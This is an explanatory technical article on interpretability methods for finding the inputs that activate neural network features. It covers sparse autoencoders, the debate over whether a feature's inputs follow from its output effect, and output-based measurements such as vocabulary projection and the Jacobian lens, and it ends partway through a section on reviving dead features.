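# Methods for recovering the input patterns that activate a neural network feature

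## What a feature is, and what recovering its inputs means

A feature of a neural network is a number that researchers read from the network's internal activity while it processes an input. Typically the number stays low on most inputs and rises on a few, and when it rises it changes what the network outputs. To interpret a feature, a researcher has to find out which inputs make it rise. Sometimes this is easy. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, takes its highest values almost entirely on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. For many other features, nobody has an example of an activating input, or the examples have nothing obvious in common. Methods for recovering input patterns start from the feature and work back to the inputs that activate it.

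### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack as alternating between attention layers, which move information from one token position to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform the vector at each position separately.

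Every layer reads the vector at a position and adds its output back to it. This vector is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It does no processing of its own, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel between layers.

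After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the output matrix, or unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. A final step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token, so raising the logit of "Obama" makes "Obama" more likely to come next. A transformer without its layers would compute the logits directly from the current token's vector, so it could only learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Anything the model predicts from wider context has to come from what the layers add to the residual stream.

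### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

The simplest feature is a neuron, one hidden unit of an MLP layer. Its activation is a single number, which *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) takes after the layer's nonlinear function. The neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

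A feature can also be a direction, meaning any vector $v$ with as many dimensions as the residual stream. If $h_t(x)$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position $t$ when the model reads the text $x$, then the direction's activation is the dot product $v \cdot h_t(x)$, which is large when the stream points strongly along $v$. Some researchers instead use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which ignores their lengths. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of direction: the weights of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations; steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to shift the model's output; and directions derived from the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning.

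Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply directions in bulk. An SAE is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 of them for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. Their SAEs first compute a weighted sum for each feature $i$ from an activation vector $h$:

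$$z_i = e_i \cdot h + b_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoder direction of the feature, the vector that reads it from the activations, and $b_i$ is a constant offset. The sum then has to clear a threshold $\theta_i$, which the SAE learns separately for each feature:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The result $f_i$ is the activation of the feature. With a threshold of 1, a weighted sum of 0.8 gives an activation of 0, and a sum of 1.3 gives exactly 1.3. Finally the decoder adds up the active features to approximate the original vector:

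$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i \, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is another constant, and $M$ is the number of features. In Gemma Scope, $M$ ranges from about 16,000 to a million. Training penalises both the squared distance between $\hat{h}$ and $h$ and the number of active features, so only a small fraction of the features are active on any one token. Lieberum and colleagues initialise each feature with identical encoder and decoder directions, but training then changes them separately. The encoder direction, which determines when an SAE feature activates, therefore usually differs from the decoder direction, which determines the feature's effect.

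Researchers use the word "feature" in two ways. Lieberum and colleagues reserve it for the concepts that a model may represent, and call the learned variables "latents". Templeton and colleagues call the learned variables features. The latter usage suits the recovery of inputs better, because a search for inputs needs only a number it can compute, whether or not that number represents a concept.

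Some SAE features never seem to activate. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2% of features were dead in their SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65%, or about 22 million features, in the one with 34 million. They expected better training to reduce the number, so presumably many of these features are failures of training. But the test can't distinguish a feature that responds to nothing from one that responds to something too rare to appear in the sample.

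### Why researchers left neurons, and why some are going back

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to inputs with no apparent connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Because of this, researchers turned to a second network, the SAE, to find features.

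The usual explanation for mixed neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. An SAE is meant to separate those concepts. Bricken and colleagues also showed, with a toy calculation, that neurons can come out mixed even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single on-or-off neuron, and the data contain four equally common situations A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, so training to predict the next token favours it.

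Work from October and November 2026 has reopened the question of whether neurons are the better unit. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. It also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known mixed neurons in vision models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide.

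How much this changes is still in dispute. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata grants that it depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". The number of neurons one would have to read also matters. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a Qwen model, at every step, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), held the increase in loss to the same 2.9% across 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if neurons are clean, there would still be many to interpret. Finding a feature's inputs is the same problem whether the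 feature is a neuron, a direction or an SAE unit, because each gives one number per token.

### The input side and the output side

A neuron from Shone and Dunlap's first study shows why it matters whether one looks at a feature's inputs or its effect on the output. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, pushes the model's output towards the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Somebody who collected only the inputs would see computer security and the New Testament, and would reasonably call the neuron polysemantic, even though it promotes the same name in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates, of the kind that much past work relied on, does not contain the name.

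A feature's input side is what makes it activate, and its output side is what its activation does to the network's output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, likewise distinguishes descriptions that predict what elicits a feature from those that predict what it contributes to the generated text. Studying the input side means feeding the network texts and recording the feature's activation, while studying the output side means changing the activation and recording what happens to the logits. For an SAE feature, the experimenter makes this change by adding $(c - f_i)\,d_i$ to the activation vector, where $c$ is the value the feature should have. This leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

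Bricken and colleagues asked that a good decomposition describe the inputs that activate each feature and give an account of its downstream effects that is consistent with that description. The Llama neuron meets this standard only after someone has noticed that the word "John" connects its inputs. Arguably, one can even infer a feature's inputs from its effect on outputs, since training shaped the two together.

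The word "activate" is also harder to apply to the same neuron, because its activation is negative in these cases. It therefore adds its fixed vector to the stream with the sign reversed. An SAE feature of the kind above cannot have a negative activation, but for neurons and plain directions a strongly negative value can matter as much as a strongly positive one, so a search has to treat each sign as a separate feature.

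### The recovery problem

The problem can now be put in one line: given a feature $f$, describe the set of inputs on which $f$ is high. A text has many token positions, so the usual convention is to score it by its best one,

$$f(x) = \max_t f_t(x),$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the activation at position $t$. The set to describe is then all texts $x$ for which $f(x)$ is at least some cutoff $\tau$.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues pose a narrower version of the problem, in which one has only a direction and must produce a text whose activations align with it. A single run of the network is enough to check such a text, but it is only one of the inputs that activate the feature. A description has to state what those inputs share, well enough to predict how the feature will behave on untested texts. Producing examples can be easier than writing a description because, as De Schamphelaere and colleagues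 point out, a text can be an instance of a concept that no one has a good word for.

The answer also depends on the cutoff. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge at its highest values, and to similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions at lower ones, so the description "the Golden Gate Bridge" is too narrow unless the cutoff is high. Researchers mostly concentrate on the top of the range, and convenience is not the only reason to do so. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence on later computation when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

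Computing $f(x)$ for one text takes one run of the network. Going the other way is hard, first of all because there are so many texts. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs just ten tokens long is

$$256{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{54}.$$

A corpus of 10 billion tokens contains at most about $10^{10}$ different ten-token passages, or one in $10^{44}$ of all possible ones. Nearly all the others are gibberish, but the feature has a value on them too, and some of those values may be high.

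A feature's activation is a single number, which is too little information to solve for the input directly, so a search is needed. Fixing the value of $v \cdot h$ constrains the residual stream along one dimension and leaves all the others free, and texts on different subjects can have the same value. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy" early in training, then grew to detect "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who knew only the first of these patterns could not have found the last by looking for similar strings.

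SAE features make the search harder because their activation is exactly zero below the threshold. If a feature is almost always off, nearly every text scores zero, so a search that uses only $f$ cannot distinguish texts that almost activate the feature from texts that are far from activating it. Using the weighted sum $z_i$ from before the threshold is applied can help somewhat, but a text that raises $z_i$ slightly may not resemble the texts that would push it over the threshold.

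Researchers use four families of methods to recover the inputs that activate a feature. Output-based methods measure which tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, then infer the contexts where those effects would help the model predict the next token. Corpus search runs the network over a large collection of text and keeps the passages on which the feature is most active. Prompt optimisation repeatedly changes a string of tokens to raise the feature's activation. Trained generators are language models that take the feature's direction as input and write text intended to activate it.

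## The argument that a feature's inputs follow from its effect on outputs

*Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in October 2023, mostly presented a feature as something that responds to a certain kind of text and, as a consequence, affects the output. In an online comment that month, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist argued that the paper should have started from the output instead. On this view, a feature is a particular change to the model's predictions, and the texts that activate it are the texts where that change improves the predictions. If this is right, anyone who knows what a feature does to the output already knows a good deal about its inputs.

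### From activations to logits in a one-layer model

The argument leans heavily on the model in the paper, a transformer with a single layer. It has an attention block, then an MLP with 512 neurons, and after that only the output matrix. The SAE reads the activations of the 512 neurons, not the residual stream, which in this model has just 128 dimensions. It therefore rewrites the vector $a$ of neuron activations as a constant plus the sum of the terms $f_i(x)\, d_i$. The MLP multiplies $a$ by its output weights $W_{\text{down}}$ and adds the result to the residual stream. A normalisation step then rescales the stream, and the output matrix $W_U$ turns it into logits. Bricken and colleagues approximate the normalisation by a fixed matrix, here $N$. Everything after the neurons is then matrix multiplication, so each feature makes its own separate contribution to the logits:

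$$\Delta \text{logits} \approx f_i(x)\, u_i, \qquad u_i = W_U\, N\, W_{\text{down}}\, d_i.$$

The vector $u_i$ is the feature's output direction. It has one number for each token in the vocabulary and is the same for every text. The text determines only how far the logits move along it. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.5 on the token " magnetic" and an activation of 4. The logit of " magnetic" goes up by 2, which multiplies its odds against any token with zero weight by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The real normalisation divides by a quantity that varies from text to text, so the size of the change is only approximate.

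The connection between the features and the inputs is more complicated, because the attention block and the neurons' own nonlinearity lie between the text and the neurons. As a result, no fixed vector shows which texts activate a feature. Nostalgebraist put the output first because of this asymmetry. An SAE trained on the last layer's activations is, to a good approximation, splitting up changes to the logits.

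By the same reasoning, the neurons seem incidental, because an MLP affects the rest of the network only through what it adds to the residual stream. $W_{\text{down}}$ maps 512 numbers to 128, so at least 384 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on later computation, yet the SAE has to reconstruct any structure in them. The comment therefore suggested that the MLP's update to the stream would have been a more natural target for the SAE than the activations.

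### Two readings of a base64 feature

Base64 encodes binary data as text using letters, digits and two symbols. Feature A/1/2357 ("A" names the transformer and "1" names one SAE trained on it) activates on base64 strings and makes tokens such as "zc" and "qn" more likely.

On the detector reading, the feature detects base64 text and raises the logits of "zc" and "qn" because such tokens are likely to come next in that text. On the output-direction reading, the feature is a direction in the space of logit changes that points towards "zc", "qn" and similar tokens. The MLP's update usually has almost no component along this direction, but it has a large one in a rare set of contexts, which happen to be base64.

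Both readings fit the same activations and logits, but the difference between them matters when searching for unseen inputs. A base64 detector should respond to other base64 text, whereas a direction towards "zc" and "qn" could be useful in any text where those tokens are unusually likely.

Bricken and colleagues scored strings by how much they looked like random base64 characters, and this score had a correlation of only 0.38 with the activation of A/1/2357. They attributed most of the gap to the score being too broad. For example, it was high on hexadecimal strings, which use only characters that also appear in base64, but which the model predicts with a different feature, A/1/3817. Hexadecimal strings need different next tokens, so the features' effects on outputs can explain why the model uses separate features. But this is weak evidence for the argument, since a sufficiently fine detector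 of input patterns would also distinguish the two kinds of string.

### Why a feature responds to "the" in materials science

The output-direction reading is more useful when the inputs look strange. One of Anthropic's larger dictionaries contained over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, which Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had not expected. Claude, which wrote the automatic descriptions, described a feature of this kind, A/1/1078, as activating on "the", especially in materials science writing. It is hard to see why a network with 512 neurons would use any of its capacity for that category.

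The feature is much less odd when one starts from its output. It makes tokens such as " magnetic", " coupling", " electron" and " scattering" more likely. A model should raise these together when a noun phrase from materials science is about to begin, and in English the word just before a noun phrase is very often "the". The training corpus, a public collection called the Pile, includes papers from the preprint server arXiv, many of which are about materials science. One would therefore expect this update most often on "the" in materials science text.

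The two descriptions also lead to different interpretations of the feature's weaker or rarer activations. In a brief look through the examples, nostalgebraist noticed that A/1/1078 sometimes seemed to activate on " each" and " with" in similar contexts. Someone who started from the promoted tokens could have predicted this, because " each" and " with" can also come before " magnetic". Someone who thinks of the feature as a detector for "the" would see these activations as errors, or as evidence of an even stranger category.

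Bricken and colleagues had made nearly the same observation. They point out that every feature in a one-layer model is also an "action feature", and give the example of another "the" feature, A/0/341. It predicts noun phrases in mathematical text, making words like "denominator" and "latter" more likely, and it activates on "special" and "this" as well as on "the".

They also use outputs to explain why there are so many "the" features. If the model had one feature for "the" and another for physics, it could only add their effects together. Suppose " Lagrangian" should go up by 6 after "the" in a physics paper, but only by 1 after other words in physics and by 1 after "the" elsewhere. Two separate features would supply only $1 + 1 = 2$, so the larger increase requires a feature that is active only for the combination. Consistent with this, the "the" feature for machine learning in the finer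 dictionaries promotes "dataset" and "classifier", while the one for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

### Many inputs can call for the same update

The comment argues informally that a feature's inputs follow from its output direction, but the training loss gives a more exact version. The loss at each token is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token $y$. If $p_v$ is the model's current probability for token $v$, and $u_{i,v}$ is the weight of feature $i$ on that token, then

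$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial f_i} = \sum_v p_v\, u_{i,v} - u_{i,y}.$$

Training pushes the activation up when this derivative is negative, which happens when the actual next token has a higher weight than the average over the model's current predictions. With a weight of 0.5 on " magnetic" and an average of 0.02, the derivative is $-0.48$ when " magnetic" comes next, which pushes the activation up strongly, and $+0.02$ when a token of zero weight comes next, which pushes it down weakly. (The SAE doesn't exist yet at this stage, so the push actually acts on the neurons, along the direction $d_i$.) A high activation therefore tends to lower the loss in contexts where the promoted tokens come next more often than the rest of the model predicts.

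The formula allows any context that the right tokens tend to follow. Words like " magnetic" and " scattering" might be just as likely in the keyword list under an abstract or in the index of a physics textbook, and neither the list nor the index has to contain "the". Inferring inputs from outputs therefore gives a set of candidate patterns that need not resemble each other.

nostalgebraist's main claim in the comment is that two things affect which of these candidates people see when they search for activating texts. One is how easy it is to learn a given pairing of input and output, which matters a lot for a network this small. The other is how often the pairing occurs in the Pile. The search finds only places where the trained network made the update, so it misses contexts where the update would help but which the network never learned to recognise. A context that the network did learn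 but that rarely occurs will probably not be among the examples that anyone reads. "The" in materials science is both common and easy to recognise, so at a glance it appears to be what the feature detects.

The comment explains what searches turn up but does not give an algorithm for searching, since it has no procedure for listing the candidates or measuring how easily a network learns one. Whether the two weights can be turned into a usable formula is a separate question. nostalgebraist did not claim that much depended on the explanation, and answered a rhetorical question about what it all implied with "I'm not sure."

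### The case for features as detectors

Much of the evidence in *Towards Monosemanticity* concerns how closely features match simple descriptions of their inputs. Text in Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which feature A/1/3450 is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, all ten randomly chosen examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. When this feature's activity didn't match the result of the paper's automatic test for DNA, the test was usually wrong. For instance, the feature activated on sequences with spaces between the triplets, but the test missed them.

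This alone doesn't favour either reading. Arabic characters are likely next tokens almost only in Arabic text, so a direction that promotes them would be just as specific.

A better argument for detectors is that the SAE was trained only to reconstruct the MLP's activations, without access to the outputs. Bricken and colleagues could therefore use the effects on the logits as an independent check on features they had already interpreted from their inputs. The counterargument is that in the last layer the activations are so closely tied to the logits that the SAE learns about the logits anyway. This assumes that an SAE trained on activations finds roughly what an SAE trained on logits would find. The comment acknowledges that the two have different reconstruction errors, and offers only a hunch that the results would be similar.

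*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the hunch. It used artificial data made from known directions and passed through an output matrix that stretched some directions up to 100 times as much as others, so that an error along the most stretched direction counted up to 10,000 times as much in the squared error on the logits. When the known directions were simple in the space before the stretching, SAEs trained in that space recovered them with an average cosine similarity of 0.84, against 0.50 for SAEs trained on the logits. When the directions were simple in logit space, SAEs trained on the logits did better, with 0.84 against 0.48. The two kinds of SAE therefore need not find the same directions, and nobody has shown which case is closer to Anthropic's one-layer model.

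The output-direction reading is hardest to reconcile with results from a second transformer, which Bricken and colleagues trained on the same data from a different random start. The inputs that activate a feature reappeared in the second model much more reliably than its direction in logit space, though one would expect that direction to reappear if it were basically what the feature is. The Arabic feature has a counterpart whose activations correlate with its own at 0.91, while their logit weights correlate at only 0.23. Another pair had an activation correlation of 0.98 and a negative correlation between logit weights.

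Bricken and colleagues think most of this mismatch is noise. A feature has some weight on every token in the vocabulary, and most of those weights are small side effects of packing many features into few neurons. The Arabic tokens have high weights in both models. When the researchers counted only the weight on the token that actually came next, multiplied by the feature's activation, the similarity between features closely tracked their activation similarity. So the correlations rule out identifying a feature with its whole vector of logit weights, but the few tokens it strongly promotes could still define it, which is all the "the" example requires.

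Even the modest version of the argument works poorly for the pair of features whose logit weights correlate negatively. Both features activate on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* that occurs in citation keys, and both predict the full stop that follows it, which is the only token with a high weight in both models. But a full stop is likely at the end of nearly every sentence, so the output gives little reason to think of citation keys. Weighting the candidate inputs by frequency makes things worse, because sentence endings are far more common than citations of one journal. Presumably other features already predict the full stop at ordinary sentence endings and this one covers a case they miss, but that can't be inferred from its output direction alone. An output direction narrows down the inputs when it promotes rare tokens that belong together, but hardly does so when it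 promotes a token that can follow almost anything.

### What changes in deeper networks

The comment concedes that the argument must fail somewhere in a deep network. In a one-layer model, only the normalisation comes between the MLP and the logits. A feature in an early layer of a large model also adds its vector to the residual stream, but dozens of later layers take the stream as input and add their outputs to it. The feature's direct effect comes from the output matrix acting on the original vector. Its indirect effects come from the changes that the vector causes in later layers.

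Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write the two kinds of effect in one expression. For a small change in the activation of a feature with decoder direction $d_i$, the change in the logits per unit of activation is

$$u_i(x) = W_U \left[\prod_{k} \left(I + J_k(x)\right)\right] d_i,$$

leaving out normalisation. The product runs over all the later attention and MLP blocks, and the matrix $J_k(x)$ describes how block $k$ responds to a small change in the stream. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the part of the change that passes the block unaltered. With two later blocks, the product expands to $I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1$, which is one direct path and three indirect ones. Ten later layers contain twenty blocks and give $2^{20}$ terms, about a million, of which only one is direct.

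The output direction now depends on the text, because the responses $J_k(x)$ do. The argument from the training loss still holds if $u_i(x)$ replaces $u_i$, so training favours a high activation where the resulting change improves the prediction. But using the argument to find inputs is now circular, because the text must be known before the output direction can be calculated.

How soon this becomes a problem depends on the layer. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) counted the SAE features whose direct effect concentrates on a coherent group of tokens, such as spelling variants of one word. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none did in the first layers, and more than half did in the last. They also compared the encoder directions with the vectors of the input tokens and found many matches in the early layers but almost none after the first third of the network. The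 exact shares depend on the cutoffs they chose, but the trend with depth remained when they varied them. So in this model, many early features are easier to describe by the tokens they respond to, and many late ones by the tokens they promote. In the middle layers, neither list of tokens is very informative. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, the share of features with a coherent direct effect was instead high at both ends of the network and lower in the middle.

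In the middle layers, a feature may have no fixed output direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared how the logits changed. Few features changed the logits in one consistent direction. In one of their tasks, a sequence of random words appears twice in the prompt, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. The features that were reliably active in this and similar tasks mostly had scattered effects, as one would expect if the right output is a different word in every prompt. A feature of this kind best fits the detector reading, because it has a clear input description, "a sequence from earlier in the prompt is repeating", but no list of promoted tokens from which anyone could infer it.

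The comment raised the question of whether an SAE could separate "direct-path features", whose logit weights make sense, from "indirect-path features", whose weights don't, but left open whether this was desirable. A sensible-looking list of promoted tokens might not be enough to tell them apart. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe two features from similar middle layers of a model that both activate on the word "green", have similar top examples and promote mostly words for green. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did not change the answer. This second feature feeds into later features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer for the hex value of green from 00FF00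 to 0000FF, which is blue.

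## Measuring a feature's output effect and building candidate inputs from it

To infer a feature's inputs from its outputs, a researcher needs a list of the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses, and a way to turn that list into texts that might activate it. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) measured output effects in two ways that take little compute, then used the resulting tokens to look for inputs to features that nobody had seen activate.

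### Vocabulary projection

Vocabulary projection needs only the model's weights. It treats the feature's vector $v_f$ as though it were the entire residual stream after the last layer, and applies the two steps that would come next, the final normalisation and the output matrix:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

The result has one number for each token in the vocabulary. The real normalisation varies from text to text, so the order of the tokens is more informative than the numbers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to a language model, GPT-4o mini, which wrote a short description of the feature.

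For an SAE feature, the decoder direction is a more natural choice than the encoder direction for measuring an output effect, since it is what the feature adds to the stream. It also did better at predicting inputs. To test a description, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher mean activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27% of descriptions based on the decoder direction passed, against 14% for the encoder direction. Comparing the encoder direction with the vectors of the input tokens, seemingly the obvious way to find activating tokens, gave a pass rate of only 16%. The sample had just 64 features and the margins of error overlap, so the result is suggestive at most.

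The calculation takes very little compute. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that it needs $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ arithmetic operations for all the MLP features of Gemma-2 2B. Running the model over 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, the sample that the feature-browsing site Neuronpedia uses, takes $3.9 \times 10^{16}$, about 140 times as many.

The formula's main weakness is that it covers only the direct path to the logits and leaves out what later layers do with the feature's vector. Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered features by setting them to high values while the model wrote text, then checked whether a judge model could match each description to the right text. Descriptions from vocabulary projection did worst in the early layers and improved with depth. This may be partly because early features have different functions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues,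 2025) examines SAE features that are active on a large share of tokens, and reports mostly structural features in early layers, semantic ones in the middle and output-related ones only at the end.

### Token change

The second measurement runs the model and so includes the later layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from the Pile and recorded the logits at every position. Then they clamped the feature, meaning that they fixed its activation at a chosen value $m$, and recorded the logits again. The score of a token $w$ is its average change:

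$$\Delta_w = \frac{1}{1024} \sum_{n=1}^{32} \sum_{t=1}^{32} \Big[ \ell_w(x_n, t \mid f = m) - \ell_w(x_n, t) \Big]$$

Here $\ell_w(x_n, t)$ is the logit of $w$ at position $t$ of prompt $x_n$. The 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most go to the model that writes the description.

This still takes little compute for a single feature, but the comparison with corpus search depends on how many features one wants to describe. One run over a corpus records every feature, whereas token change needs a separate clamped run for each. Neuronpedia's sample contains 3.2 million tokens and a clamped run contains 1,024, so the two methods take about the same compute at 3,000 features, and corpus search takes less beyond that. With a corpus of billions of tokens, token change takes less compute for up to millions of features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues list token change as the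 method that needs the least compute to describe every MLP feature, but their figure of $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations is enough for only a handful of clamped runs.

It is also odd to measure a feature on random prompts, because it would normally be inactive on nearly all of them. Goel and colleagues found that suppressing a feature for "green" changed the colour's hexadecimal code, but this effect would probably be small on prompts that contain no colour codes. The clamping value also matters. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered a feature for purchasing too strongly, the model wrote "purchase" repeatedly, and logit changes measured in that state may have little to do with what the feature normally does.

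Both methods can describe a feature only in words from the model's vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give positional features as a case where this may fail. A feature that tracks a token's position in the text could strongly affect later attention layers, but there are no particular words it should promote.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a newer measurement, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It takes later layers into account but needs no separate runs for each feature. For a layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream at position $t$ would alter the final-layer stream at that position and at every later position $t'$. This gives a matrix of derivatives, or Jacobian, which they average over positions and over 1,000 prompts $x$:

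$$J_\ell = \underset{x,\; t \le t'}{\text{mean}} \; \frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}(x)}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}(x)}$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. For a feature's vector $v_f$, the J-lens scores the tokens as $W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell v_f)$. This would be vocabulary projection if $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, but the J-lens first translates the vector from the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer. Once $J_\ell$ is estimated, reading another feature from the same layer takes only matrix multiplication. *U-Space* (2026) cites a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that a lens estimated from only ten prompts is better than the established alternatives.

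The J-lens averages over texts, which avoids the circularity of output directions that depend on the text. However, averaging can cancel effects that differ between texts. If a feature raises the logit of " cat" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average is zero. This cancellation is likely to affect the features for repeating an earlier sequence that Hoang and colleagues studied.

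There is some theory for why an average of derivatives should work at all. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, consider the best linear prediction of $y$, the average final-layer stream at the present and later positions, from the activation $h$ at layer $\ell$. If $h$ has a Gaussian distribution, the slope of that prediction is exactly the average Jacobian:

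$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}(y,h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Real activations are not Gaussian, and the layers in between are not linear. Yan and colleagues found that both sources of error grow with distance from the output in Qwen3-8B. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' report that readings from roughly the first third of the model are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. The J-lens therefore helps most in the middle of the network, where vocabulary projection is already unreliable, but it doesn't make the earliest layers readable. *U-Space* mentions a later variant, the R-Lens, that limits how much error builds up and gives cleaner readings of early layers.

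To read a direction with the J-lens, one can rank all the tokens or look for a short list that reconstructs it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the ranking as a dot product between the activation and a separate direction for each token $w$,

$$d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^\top\, \Gamma^\top u_w,$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row of the output matrix and $\Gamma$ contains the learned scaling factors of the final normalisation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks tokens for a direction in this way, and also approximates the direction as a sum of a few token directions with non-negative weights. The second method gives a less repetitive list, since a ranking tends to contain many near-synonyms.

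However, such a list can leave out most of the direction. Gurnee and colleagues approximated vectors for about 100 concepts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 using 16 token directions each, which accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance. That small part had most of the influence on what the model reported about the concept, so the token list is informative about the model's words. A search for inputs also has to consider the rest of the vector, which may well affect when a feature activates.

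A top token in vocabulary projection is one that the feature makes more likely to come next, whereas a top token in the J-lens might come next, later, or only if someone asked. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" came top in the J-lens although the model was not about to write it. For the J-lens, the argument from the training loss would therefore suggest texts in which the token could come up at some point, and there are many more of these than texts in which it is likely to come next.

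### Reviving dead features

Dead features are a good test of whether a feature's output effect can help find inputs that activate it, because no known input activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs were dead. They sampled 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead in Gemma-2 2B, spread evenly across layers and across residual-stream and MLP SAEs.

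For each feature, they made about 1,600 candidate prompts. Google's Gemini wrote 150 sentences from the feature's output-based descriptions. Each of the other 1,450 prompts was a start token, which marks the beginning of a text, followed by one or more tokens picked at random from those the feature promotes or suppresses. Of these prompts, 250 had two such tokens, 250 had three, 200 had five, 200 had 12, 100 had 25 and 50 had 32, which leaves about 400 with one. They counted a feature as revived if any of its prompts activated it.

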